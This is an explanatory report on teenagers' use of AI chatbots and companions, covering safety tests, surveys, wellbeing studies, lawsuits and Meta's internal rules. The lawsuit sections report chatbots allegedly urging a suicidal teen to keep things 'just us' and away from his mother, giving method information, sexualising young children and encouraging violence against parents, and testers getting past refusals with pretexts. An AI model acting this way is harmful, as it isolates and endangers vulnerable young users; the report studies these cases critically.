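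OpenAI had also promised that the new version would not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. The testers checked this with 168 prompts on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies were nearly the same as the earlier version's. ChatGPT still described things it enjoyed. In both rounds, when a tester mentioned having friends who thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered that the tester did not have to stop. It regularly suggested talking to a trusted adult about problems with other people, but rarely about the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

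Three psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, a much better safeguard against biased coding than the campaign groups had used. The share of replies to those 201 prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. Common Sense Media's headline finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four necessary referrals. This measure counts referrals to hotlines, professionals and medical services, but not advice to tell a trusted adult, which rose from 87% to 94%. ChatGPT missed 23% of the necessary referrals before the launch and 26% after it, a difference of about six prompts.

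Common Sense Media acknowledges other weaknesses in the comparison. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and nobody measured whether the raters agreed with one another. OpenAI disputes that the results show how its safeguards work in practice. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's claim that under-18 users saw more hotline information during the same period. That claim could be true without contradicting the test, which used a fixed set of 201 messages. Among real teenagers, the total would also rise if more of them wrote about a crisis.

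Commercial interests could bias these assessments in the other direction. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* discloses that its testing institute gets part of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. The institute keeps control of what it publishes, and it rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk", which does not suggest leniency. It also shares its findings with each company before publication. If ParentsTogether Action had done the same, it would have avoided one of Character.AI's complaints.

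Most of the 2025 results describe products that have since changed. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT a month after the CCDH test, and Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors two months after the ParentsTogether Action study. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) says the platform is still running during the company's bankruptcy but will shut down if no suitable buyer appears. Replika removed explicit features in 2023, but a presentation by Robb notes that it kept its core design, which encourages attachment.

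## Surveys of young users and studies of their conversations

Most American teenagers have used a chatbot. Estimates of how many use one for companionship range from about one in ten to nearly three in four, mainly because surveys word the question differently.

### How many use a chatbot for company

Common Sense Media has published two of the main surveys. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) covers 1,060 US teenagers surveyed in April and May 2025, and *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children surveyed in March 2026. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), from the nonpartisan polling organisation Pew Research Center, covers 1,458 teenagers surveyed in autumn 2025. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 pupils in schools that take part in its programmes. *Massive New Study Shows How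 Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people, many of them young adults.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | US, aged 13–17 | Had ever used an "AI companion" | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | US, aged 13–17 | Used one for social interaction or a relationship | 33% |
| McClain and colleagues | US, aged 13–17 | Had used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
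| McClain and colleagues | US, aged 13–17 | Had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| The Jed Foundation | US middle and high school pupils | Talked to AI for companionship | Over 10% |
| Common Sense Media | US AI users, aged 9–17 | Had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| Gault (Gallup) | 16 countries, aged 15–22 | Had used AI as a companion | 33% |

The 72% figure depends on a broad definition. Robb and Mann first told respondents that AI companions are "like digital friends or characters" for conversations that feel personal and meaningful. They named Character.AI and Replika, but added that ChatGPT or Claude could count if used as companions. A teenager who had once asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend could fairly answer yes. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some respondents might have confused companions with ordinary assistants, although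 he thought a lot of teenagers were probably still using companions.

More specific questions gave lower figures. In the same survey, 18% of all respondents used companions to practise conversation or social skills, 12% for emotional or mental health support, 12% for role-play, 9% as a friend and 8% for romantic or flirtatious exchanges. The 12% for emotional support matches the figure from Pew, which asked about nearly the same thing. In total, 52% used a companion at least a few times a month, and 13% did so daily.

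Combining answers can also inflate a figure. In the Jed Foundation's preliminary results, just over one in ten pupils talked to AI for companionship, but nearly three in five used it when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) combines these two uses and reports nearly two-thirds. That total counts pupils who asked for help with exam nerves and pupils who treat a chatbot as a boyfriend equally.

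Even the phrase "companion app" may not mean the same thing to everyone. Among the 11- to 15-year-olds studied by Kim and colleagues, 94% had used a chatbot and 58% a companion app. Of their parents, 52% reported using a companion app, but in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), only 4% of US adults said they used chatbots for companionship. Either Kim's online volunteers were unusually keen on AI or many of them understood the term loosely.

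Many users are younger than 13, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots. In a survey of 1,211 children, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one. About a quarter of 9- to 12-year-olds used one at least weekly, compared with nearly half of teenagers. Use for emotional support also seems to be growing. ICT&health's *One in five teens use AI for mental health support* reports that 19% of adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, anxious, angry or stressed, up from 13% a year earlier.

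### What young people like and dislike

Robb and Mann let users of AI companions choose up to three reasons for using them. The most common were entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%). Users also wanted advice (18%), valued having someone available at any time (17%) and liked not being judged (14%). Fewer than one in ten said companions helped them feel less lonely.

Of the companion users, 39% said they had used a social skill from these conversations in real life, most often starting a conversation. Girls were more likely than boys to report using such a skill (45% against 34%). Nobody tested whether the users' skills had improved.

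Some young people turn to chatbots for comfort about everyday worries. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be a Bridge to Care* describes a survey of more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, of whom 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. About two-thirds of that group said they had turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in, so they might tell nobody if they stopped using it.

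Privacy is part of the appeal, since 12% of the companion users Robb and Mann surveyed said they could tell a chatbot things they would not tell friends or family. But the company running the chatbot receives what they write. In June 2025, Character.AI's terms gave it a perpetual, irrevocable licence to store, modify and commercialise users' content. While 33% of companion users said they had discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person, 24% said they had shared personal or private information, so some must have confided a serious matter without thinking of it as personal or private.

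About a third of companion users (34%) had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, though for most of them this had happened only once or twice. In 2026, Common Sense Media asked chatbot users aged 9 to 17 whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something that "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". 17% said yes, and only a third of them had told a trusted adult about the most recent incident. The two surveys covered different ages and products, so the lower figure in 2026 is not evidence that chatbots became safer.

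Neither question separated sexual content from violence, bad advice or a creepy tone. Both would also miss flattering or romantic messages that a child enjoyed, and human grooming often begins with such messages. Robb and Mann similarly warn that teenagers may see inappropriate content as normal or be reluctant to report it. These figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how many children receive grooming-like replies.

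In Robb and Mann's most quoted finding on preference, 31% of teenagers found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends. Robb and Mann asked all 1,060 respondents this question, including the 28% who had never used a companion, so some of the answers are guesses. In 2026, when Common Sense Media asked children whom they would talk to first about their feelings or personal problems, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among the least happy children, 16% chose a chatbot. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings with AI said they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people did.

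### Three explanations for the link with loneliness

Lonely young people use AI more. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Pupils who told the Jed Foundation that they used AI for companionship or when upset were lonelier than other pupils, had poorer mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

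A 14-year-old might report in a survey that she is lonely and talks to a chatbot every evening. She may have turned to the chatbot because her best friend moved away. Or she may have tried it for fun, stopped answering her friends' messages and found that they no longer invited her out. Or her parents may be fighting, so she stays in her room, where she sees fewer people and has more time to spend on her phone. Her two answers would be the same in each case, but taking away the chatbot would have different effects. It would help if the chatbot had displaced her friends, deprive her of some comfort if her best friend had moved away, and probably change little if the trouble was at home.

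Some evidence suggests a common cause. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* reports that the heaviest users in one survey included young people who had experienced bullying, put-downs from their parents or violence at home. Any of these could make someone both lonely and eager for a sympathetic listener. Age might also contribute to the pattern in Common Sense Media's data, since teenagers are more likely than younger children to use AI daily and may also be lonelier.

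That survey's comparison by frequency of use has another weakness. The survey counted image generators and the summaries above search results as AI, so a daily user may not have been using a chatbot. A comparison by loneliness is more relevant. Among AI users who often or sometimes felt lonely, 45% had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. This fits the idea that lonely children seek out chatbots, but it does not rule out the other explanations.

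### Studies of wellbeing

Why people use a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), first released as *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. People who used it more intensively reported higher wellbeing overall. But those who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower wellbeing, particularly if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. A parent or researcher who counts only hours could therefore miss users who are struggling.

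People with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose, as social compensation theory predicts, but the relationship was weak. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who named companionship. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their results also fit all three explanations.

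*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, which the study links to less interaction with other people. Following the same people over time can show which change came first, so this is better evidence than a single survey that companionship displaces friends. However, 63% of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and they may have differed from those who did. A worsening home life could also make someone both keep using a chatbot and see fewer people.

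Other results are mixed. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. In one comparison, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted lower loneliness later, but it also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which predicted more loneliness. A stricter model, meant to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, did not produce a usable result. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which users of AI companions had higher wellbeing, with the strongest association among the loneliest.

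*Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research by Yuan and colleagues, who combined interviews with an analysis of social media posts over time. Users of AI companions said the chatbots gave them emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations, but their posts showed increases in several kinds of language associated with distress.

Research that follows adolescents over time is at an early stage. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health may seek out AI, and that using it may then make their problems worse. If so, a lonely child might get some relief from a chatbot at first and still end up lonelier, so asking whether loneliness or chatbot use came first would be too simple.

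### What real conversations contain

Chat records can show what people do not mention in a survey. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 237 participants donated 4,664 chat sessions containing 464,687 messages. Language models summarised the sessions and sorted them by topic, and a session could have several topics. Emotional or social support appeared in 80% of sessions, romantic role-play in 68% and role-play about illicit or taboo subjects in 31%.

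Only 12% of the people surveyed named companionship as their main purpose. Even among donors who used Character.AI mainly for entertainment, about four in five records included romantic exploration. Some of this was storytelling rather than attachment to the character. Still, if teenagers behave similarly, more of them may use companions romantically than the 8% who told Robb and Mann that they did.

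The percentages cannot be applied to minors because all the donors were adults. Comparable records from children are very scarce. Yu and colleagues collected 253 conversations from 11 Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. They chose eight excerpts for variety and did not report how often romantic, sexual or self-harm talk appeared, though 11 users would be too few to generalize from in any case.

Companies have far more complete records. Meta's figure for sexual replies to under-18s (0.02%) is the closest thing to a rate for minors. A more useful figure would be the share of teenage accounts that receive any sexual reply in a month, with conversations the user steered toward sex counted separately from those the chatbot did. A similar count for self-harm would have to distinguish a child asking for help from a chatbot encouraging harm. A company could produce these counts without publishing anyone's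 messages, although it would have to account for children who give a false age.

### What parents and psychologists would accept

Yu and colleagues used the excerpts to interview parents and experts in developmental psychology. Each participant in the main study reviewed four excerpts. Neither group judged whether a conversation was acceptable by its topic alone. They also considered the child's maturity and any history of trauma, how often such conversations happened, and whether the child or the chatbot was leading. These factors distinguish a 17-year-old who occasionally writes a love story from a withdrawn 13-year-old whose chatbot character keeps introducing romance.

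Parents worried that a character might promote values contrary to the family's beliefs about sex or politics. The experts were more concerned about social development, because a text conversation has no facial expressions or tone of voice to learn from. Participants suggested film-style age ratings, cards stating a character's age and likely behaviour, and "soft stops" that redirect a conversation instead of abruptly refusing to continue.

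Parents and experts disagreed most about what parents should see. Parents wanted notifications about subjects such as sex, drugs and bullying, along with summaries of risky conversations. The experts preferred to alert adults only in a crisis and to give the young person more support within the app. Their approach protects teenagers' privacy and makes them less likely to hide their chatbot use. But grooming-like conversations can develop for weeks without anything that looks like a crisis, so apps would also need some way to detect gradual patterns.

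Yu and colleagues recruited participants through an online research platform, and the experts needed only a relevant degree or work experience. Their interviews help explain how adults reason about these conversations, but do not show what most parents want or what teenagers would tolerate.

### The case that the alarm exceeds the evidence

The surveys that caused much of the alarm also give sceptics some support, because they suggest that young people in general have not abandoned their friends for chatbots. In Robb and Mann's data, 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with AI companions, and only 6% spent more time with the companions. Gault reports that about 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that just 11% of teenage users enjoyed AI "a lot", and only 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the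 one platform they could not live without.

The differences in wellbeing can also be small. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, daily AI users rated their happiness an average of 7.9 out of 10, against 8.5 for children who never used AI. More than 80% of the daily users rated it 7 or higher. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, concludes that studies have documented dependence and displacement in some groups but have not measured how much of either chatbots cause across the population. The randomised trials of companion use in adults found no significant average effect on social health or loneliness.

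Alarm could do harm if it led adults to take away support that lonely people rely on. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites research in which 90% of students using a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. It suggests that the chatbot may be a lifeline for some students in acute distress. One would expect high loneliness among users of a service that reaches people who need it, just as hospital patients are less healthy than the general public.

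This is a strong argument against claims that chatbots are making teenagers in general lonely or unhappy, but a much weaker one against the concern that they seriously harm a few, since survey averages, like trial averages, can hide such harm. Only 1% of the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey, about eight teenagers, said they spent much more time with companions than with friends.

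## Lawsuits over individual children

Outsiders rarely get to read what a chatbot wrote to one child over weeks or months, but when a family sues, its lawyers publish parts of that record, with dates and an account of the child's life. Researchers can use these complaints much as doctors use detailed reports on single patients. However, the families' lawyers wrote the complaints to win and chose which messages to quote, and no trial has tested their accounts.

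| Child | Chatbot | Harm the family blames on it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer III, 14, Florida | Character.AI | Death by suicide, February 2024 | Settlement in principle |
| Boy, 17, Texas | Character.AI | Encouragement of self-harm and of violence against his parents | Settlement in principle |
| Girl, 9 when she began, Texas | Character.AI | Sexualised conversations | Settlement in principle |
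| Juliana Peralta, 13, Colorado | Character.AI | Death by suicide, November 2023 | Settlement in principle |
| Adam Raine, 16, California | ChatGPT | Death by suicide, April 2025 | Pending |
| Girl, 9, California | PolyBuzz | Sexual role-play, emotional distress | Filed in December 2026 |

### Sewell Setzer III

Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died about ten months later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. She alleges that he became intensely attached to a persona based on a *Game of Thrones* character and increasingly isolated from other people. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports her claim that the conversations were sexually explicit.

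At one point Setzer told the persona that he was having suicidal thoughts. According to screenshots in the lawsuit, it promised not to hate him for his answer and asked, "Have you actually been considering suicide?" A school counsellor might ask this just as directly, but would then bring in a parent or a doctor, which a persona that stays in character as a girlfriend cannot do.

Garcia also alleges that in the boy's last conversations, after he again expressed suicidal thoughts, the persona urged him to come home to it. That line would be ordinary in a love story, but a boy in despair could read it as an invitation to die. A filter that searches for words about self-harm would probably miss such a message.

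Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, denied the allegations in court, according to PolitiFact. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that, besides money, Garcia's 116-page complaint sought court orders requiring warnings that the platform was unsuitable for minors and limiting how the company collected and used their data. In May 2025, a federal judge let the case proceed without accepting, at that stage, the defence that a chatbot's output is protected speech. A judge deciding whether a case may proceed assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that they were.

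### The Texas families and Juliana Peralta

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. One family's daughter was nine when an older pupil introduced her to the app. Futurism reports her family's allegation that she then had "hypersexualized interactions" on it. The other family alleges that a chatbot encouraged their 17-year-old son to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time.

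Unlike children who have died, both of these children could in principle explain what the messages meant to them, though a child's memory can change during a lawsuit. The boy's case also differs from the usual picture of grooming. A groomer typically wins over the parents or hides from them, whereas this chatbot allegedly made an everyday family quarrel much worse.

Juliana Peralta died three months before Setzer, but her parents did not sue until September 2025. NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter's Suicide* (2025) lists Character Technologies, its founders and Google as defendants. The family alleges that she told a persona based on a video-game character about her suicidal thoughts. Other personas, including some from children's stories, had sexual conversations with her, which the chatbots often started. Someone who reviewed only one of these chats would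 have missed either the suicidal thoughts or the sexual role-play.

The lawyers for Peralta's parents filed two more suits against Character.AI on the same day. The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) also accuses Google of misleading parents by rating the app as safe from age 13 in its app store. Peralta was 13, so even an accurate age check using that rating would have allowed her to use the app.

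In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to a "settlement in principle" (Fortune, 2026) with families from several states, including Colorado, Texas and New York. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The families had claimed negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability.

A company may settle because the evidence against it is strong, or because a trial over a child's death would be expensive and damaging even if the company won. The settlement is therefore weak evidence of who was right, and it means no jury will hear experts argue about the full chat histories. Character.ai's chief executive later cited legal pressures among the reasons for the company's bankruptcy, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

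### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine used ChatGPT, not a companion app or a romantic persona. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which the law firm Edelson PC wrote for his parents, he started using it regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish, and also asked about universities and the rules for young drivers. Late that autumn, he wrote that he felt lonely and had no happiness, and that his grandmother and his dog had died. In December, he told ChatGPT that he sometimes found the thought of suicide calming. He told it about four suicide attempts in March and April 2025, and died on 11 April.

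His parents allege that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. They link the increase to OpenAI's decision in February to take self-harm off its list of prohibited subjects and tell the model to "take extra care" instead. The timing fits their account, but it would fit equally well if he wrote more because he was getting worse for other reasons.

In some of the messages they quote, ChatGPT contrasted itself with Adam's family. After Adam said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people see. It said that it had seen everything and was "Still listening. Still your friend." After Adam had a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT told him it was wise to "avoid opening up to your mom about this kind of pain."

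Minutes later, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". The reply appealed to closeness in a way that worked against his wish for someone to intervene, which comes very near to emotional manipulation. But the complaint leaves out some words in the middle of the reply, and they could matter. In the same exchange, ChatGPT offered to help him think about whom he could safely talk to, before adding that they could keep it "just us".

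The Raines also allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a note to his parents. When he said he intended to die that night, it gently suggested reaching out for help and then continued the conversation.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Many individual flags were therefore uncertain, but the trend was much clearer, as the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory had also recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". A system that added up the warnings for each user could have detected a crisis even if no single message was conclusive.

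*OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) covers the original complaint, in which the family contrasted more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam with 1,275 by ChatGPT. This count was also widely reported, but it is weaker evidence because it does not measure encouragement. A chatbot usually writes much longer messages than a teenager does, and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

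### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also says that, in his last weeks, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

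OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its terms of use and deliberately got around its safety filters by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The argument about the terms is unconvincing on safety, because a rule against discussing suicide cannot be expected to protect a suicidal 16-year-old. The argument about the filters matters more, since it bears on whether the product worked as its designers intended. The Raines answer that ChatGPT itself suggested an innocent explanation Adam could give for his questions. Campaigners who tested ChatGPT with fake teenage accounts later that year also got past its refusals with a simple pretext, so doing this did not require a determined user.

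The two sides agree on some of the facts. The family's own complaint records several occasions when ChatGPT mentioned crisis resources or medical help. It also quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's point about earlier risk. The two sides dispute whether referrals are enough when the chatbot then continues the conversation, and whether its other messages, such as one advising Adam against telling his mother, could outweigh even a hundred suggestions to talk to someone.

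OpenAI (2025) says the messages in the original complaint are selective and need context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and said in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. An independent reader with the whole record could check how many referrals ChatGPT made, where each came in the conversation and what ChatGPT wrote next.

Outside the lawsuit, OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", and that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The notoriously flattering update to GPT-4o cannot explain Adam's chats, because OpenAI began releasing it after his death, later in April 2025. If flattery contributed to his death, it came from earlier versions of the model.

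The case is still pending. In February 2026, a judge grouped 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until another judge could take charge (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, but the Raines opposed it. Their case was the oldest, so they probably had the most to lose from a delay. By October 2026, lawyers expected more suits to join the group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

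The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, have sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, accuses the company of negligence. The family alleges that he had discussed nihilism, death and suicide with ChatGPT as philosophical subjects. The parents of a 13-year-old girl have filed a similar suit against Google, claiming that she used its AI on a school computer to plan a possible suicide and her funeral, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026).

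### A nine-year-old on PolyBuzz

The newest case concerns a much younger child and a much shorter relationship. *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured* (Barmann, 2026) describes a suit that a California mother filed in Los Angeles in the first week of December 2026. Her nine-year-old daughter allegedly saw an advertisement for PolyBuzz on YouTube, although her account was associated with a child under 13. The girl downloaded the app from Google's store, which rates it for users 17 and over, without facing an age check. Early in the chats, she indicated that she was under 13. The chatbot posed as a classmate and described sexual acts with her.

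Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026) reports that the role-play lasted for days. The mother says that her daughter's behaviour changed and that she now needs ongoing therapy. The mother is suing Google and the app's maker, Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, for negligence, product liability and breach of California's new chatbot law. Neither company had commented by 4 December.

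If the allegations are true, one part of Google had information about the girl's age that another part did not use. The Peralta family complains that Character.AI's age rating was too low, but PolyBuzz's rating was suitably high and apparently did not keep the girl out. PolyBuzz also has a teen mode that blocks inappropriate conversations and stays on once selected, but a nine-year-old who has arrived through an advertisement is unlikely to look for it.

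A classmate persona also undermines parents' advice to be wary of strange adults, because it seems to be another child. Human offenders have long pretended to be children online for the same reason. In this case, the deception may have come from a character description rather than from anyone's plan to reach this girl.

### What recurs and what differs

Gradual disclosure is clearest in Adam Raine's case. He talked to the chatbot about schoolwork, then hobbies, then loneliness and finally suicidal thoughts. Each step was small, and the chatbot responded with interest each time. Setzer's attachment also developed over months. In the PolyBuzz case, however, the girl was allegedly in sexual role-play within days. A parent who watches only for a slowly growing attachment could miss a case like hers.

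A chatbot playing a romantic partner can be expected to seek exclusivity, because characters in love stories commonly want each other to themselves. This behavior is more surprising from a general-purpose assistant, since helping with homework gives it no reason to compare itself with the user's brother. The complaint alone does not show whether training or the tone of the conversation produced the behavior.

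The Raine complaint alleges that the chatbot explicitly discouraged the teenager from telling his parents. The Texas boy's chatbot allegedly encouraged outright hostility towards his parents. The main allegations in the Setzer and PolyBuzz cases concern sexual conversation and attachment, which a child may hide out of embarrassment without being asked to.

The chatbots' crisis responses failed in different ways. The chatbot persona Setzer was talking to allegedly stayed in character after he disclosed suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT recognised the danger to Adam Raine at least some of the time and gave him the standard advice, but left him to follow it on his own. Neither family describes receiving an alert while their son was alive.

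These differences affect which safeguards would have helped. A ban on romantic personas for minors might have prevented the relationships that Garcia and the PolyBuzz mother describe. It would not have helped Adam Raine, who was not talking to a persona. An alert to parents after repeated signs of suicidal intent might have helped him, but not a nine-year-old who was not suicidal. Parents are also less likely to spot the risk when a teenager uses ChatGPT to study chemistry than when the app is full of virtual boyfriends.

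The term "grooming-like" fits the sexual conversations with Setzer and the younger children better than it fits the Raine case. ChatGPT's alleged conduct towards Adam had no sexual element. It resembled grooming mainly because it allegedly drew him towards one confidant and away from his family.

### Why the cases cannot show how common the harm is

These lawsuits document, message by message, how a child came to rely on a chatbot and how it answered at dangerous moments. If the transcripts are accurate, they show that a product can produce such replies to a real child. They also make the proposed mechanism easier to judge. A teenager who believes only a chatbot understands him is plausibly less likely to ask his parents for help.

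The lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI in June 2026, while ChatGPT already had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Dividing one number by the other would be meaningless, partly because many harmed families never sue. The Raines learned of their son's conversations only because they searched his devices after his death. Other parents may be unable to unlock a phone, or may never think to check a homework app.

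Lawsuits can also overstate the harm, because families sue after a catastrophe and the cases leave out teenagers who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and then got help. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among so many people in distress, some would die even if the chatbot helped more of them than it harmed, so a long conversation about suicide before a death does not prove that the conversation caused it.

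Lawyers also select cases, and they naturally prefer those with preserved messages, a sympathetic child and a company that can pay. In the petition that led to the Superior Court of California's February order, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project said they had brought the first wrongful-death case against Character.AI and had since taken on five other families with claims against the company.

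The filings also reuse language. The petition covers eight suits over ChatGPT, including the Raines', and summarizes their allegations in a list of design features that is nearly word for word the one in the Raine complaint, including a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details". The Tech Justice Law Project also represented the Raines when they first sued. When several complaints describe a chatbot in the same way, part of the resemblance may come from the lawyers who wrote them, so the dated messages in the complaints are better evidence of a pattern than the lawyers' descriptions.

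### What proof of causation would require

No court has found that a chatbot caused the death or injury of any of these children. The Character.AI cases ended in settlements, and the other two are undecided.

A finding would first need evidence that chatbots can cause this kind of harm. The experiments on adults are of limited use because they measured how long people stayed in a conversation or how lonely they felt, not suicide. Studies that followed many young users, including some already at risk, would be more relevant. They would need to compare similar teenagers with similar problems who used different chatbots, or none.

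To decide what happened to one child, the court would then need the complete chat history, medical and school records, and testimony from people who knew the child. In Adam Raine's case, this evidence would have to cover the years before he used ChatGPT and any information about suicide that he found elsewhere. Earlier suicidal thoughts are an alternative explanation for a death, but they do not rule out the company's liability. They may have made him more susceptible to a bad reply, and once he had disclosed them, the company had a reason to take more care. In US civil cases, a company can generally be liable for a harm even if its product was not the only cause.

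These suits tend to mix two claims. One is that the chatbot made a child's condition worse, which requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. The other is that the chatbot failed to protect a child who was already in danger, which requires a comparison with a safer product. OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is a partial answer to the second claim but a poor answer to the first, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline and still deepen a teenager's isolation.

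Experts could test part of the second claim directly by giving the child's messages to the original model many times, with and without a safeguard, and counting how often the replies encouraged secrecy and how often they urged the child to tell a parent. This method is limited because a child who received different replies would have written different messages afterwards. A court would still have to judge whether better replies, or an alert to the parents, would probably have changed what the child did.

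## Company documents and government investigations

Families who sue usually start with one child's messages. State lawyers, and reporters with sources inside a company, have sometimes obtained internal documents, such as rules for chatbots, warnings from safety staff and counts of users. These documents can sometimes show whether anyone at the company knew about a problem or approved the chatbot's behaviour, which a chat history can't.

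### Meta's rules on romance with children

In August 2025, Reuters published excerpts from Meta's internal guidelines for staff and contractors on which chatbot replies to treat as acceptable. The guidelines permitted romantic or sensual conversation with a child but prohibited describing sexual acts to a child during role-play. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

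Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said that the passages about children were mistakes and inconsistent with its policies. Several departments had approved the document, which makes an accident less likely than it would be in one employee's draft, though still possible in a long manual. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them.

The document set out what Meta would tolerate, not necessarily what it preferred, so it is not evidence that Meta wanted its chatbots to flirt with children. But a contractor who approved a flirtatious reply to a 13-year-old could have been following the rules. Companies use contractors' judgments to train their chatbots, so a permissive rule can affect far more conversations than contractors review.

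The attorneys general of 44 US states and territories wrote to a dozen AI companies on 25 August. In the letter, published by their national association, NAAG (2025), they accused Meta of approving assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The quoted words are Reuters' description of Meta's rules, not the text of the rules. The attorneys general argued that conduct that is illegal for a person is not excused when a machine does it. They also told the companies that access to users' conversations made them the most immediate defence against harm.

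The letter ends with a warning that companies will answer for it if they "knowingly harm kids". A company's knowledge often affects whether a court holds it liable and how large the penalty is, so both sides fight over internal documents.

### What New Mexico obtained from Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. Some of Meta's internal messages about its AI characters, which the state obtained through the lawsuit, became public in January 2026. Reuters reported that members of Meta's safety staff had objected to building chatbots for romantic companionship, particularly where minors were involved. In a March 2024 message, an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused and attributed the decision to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

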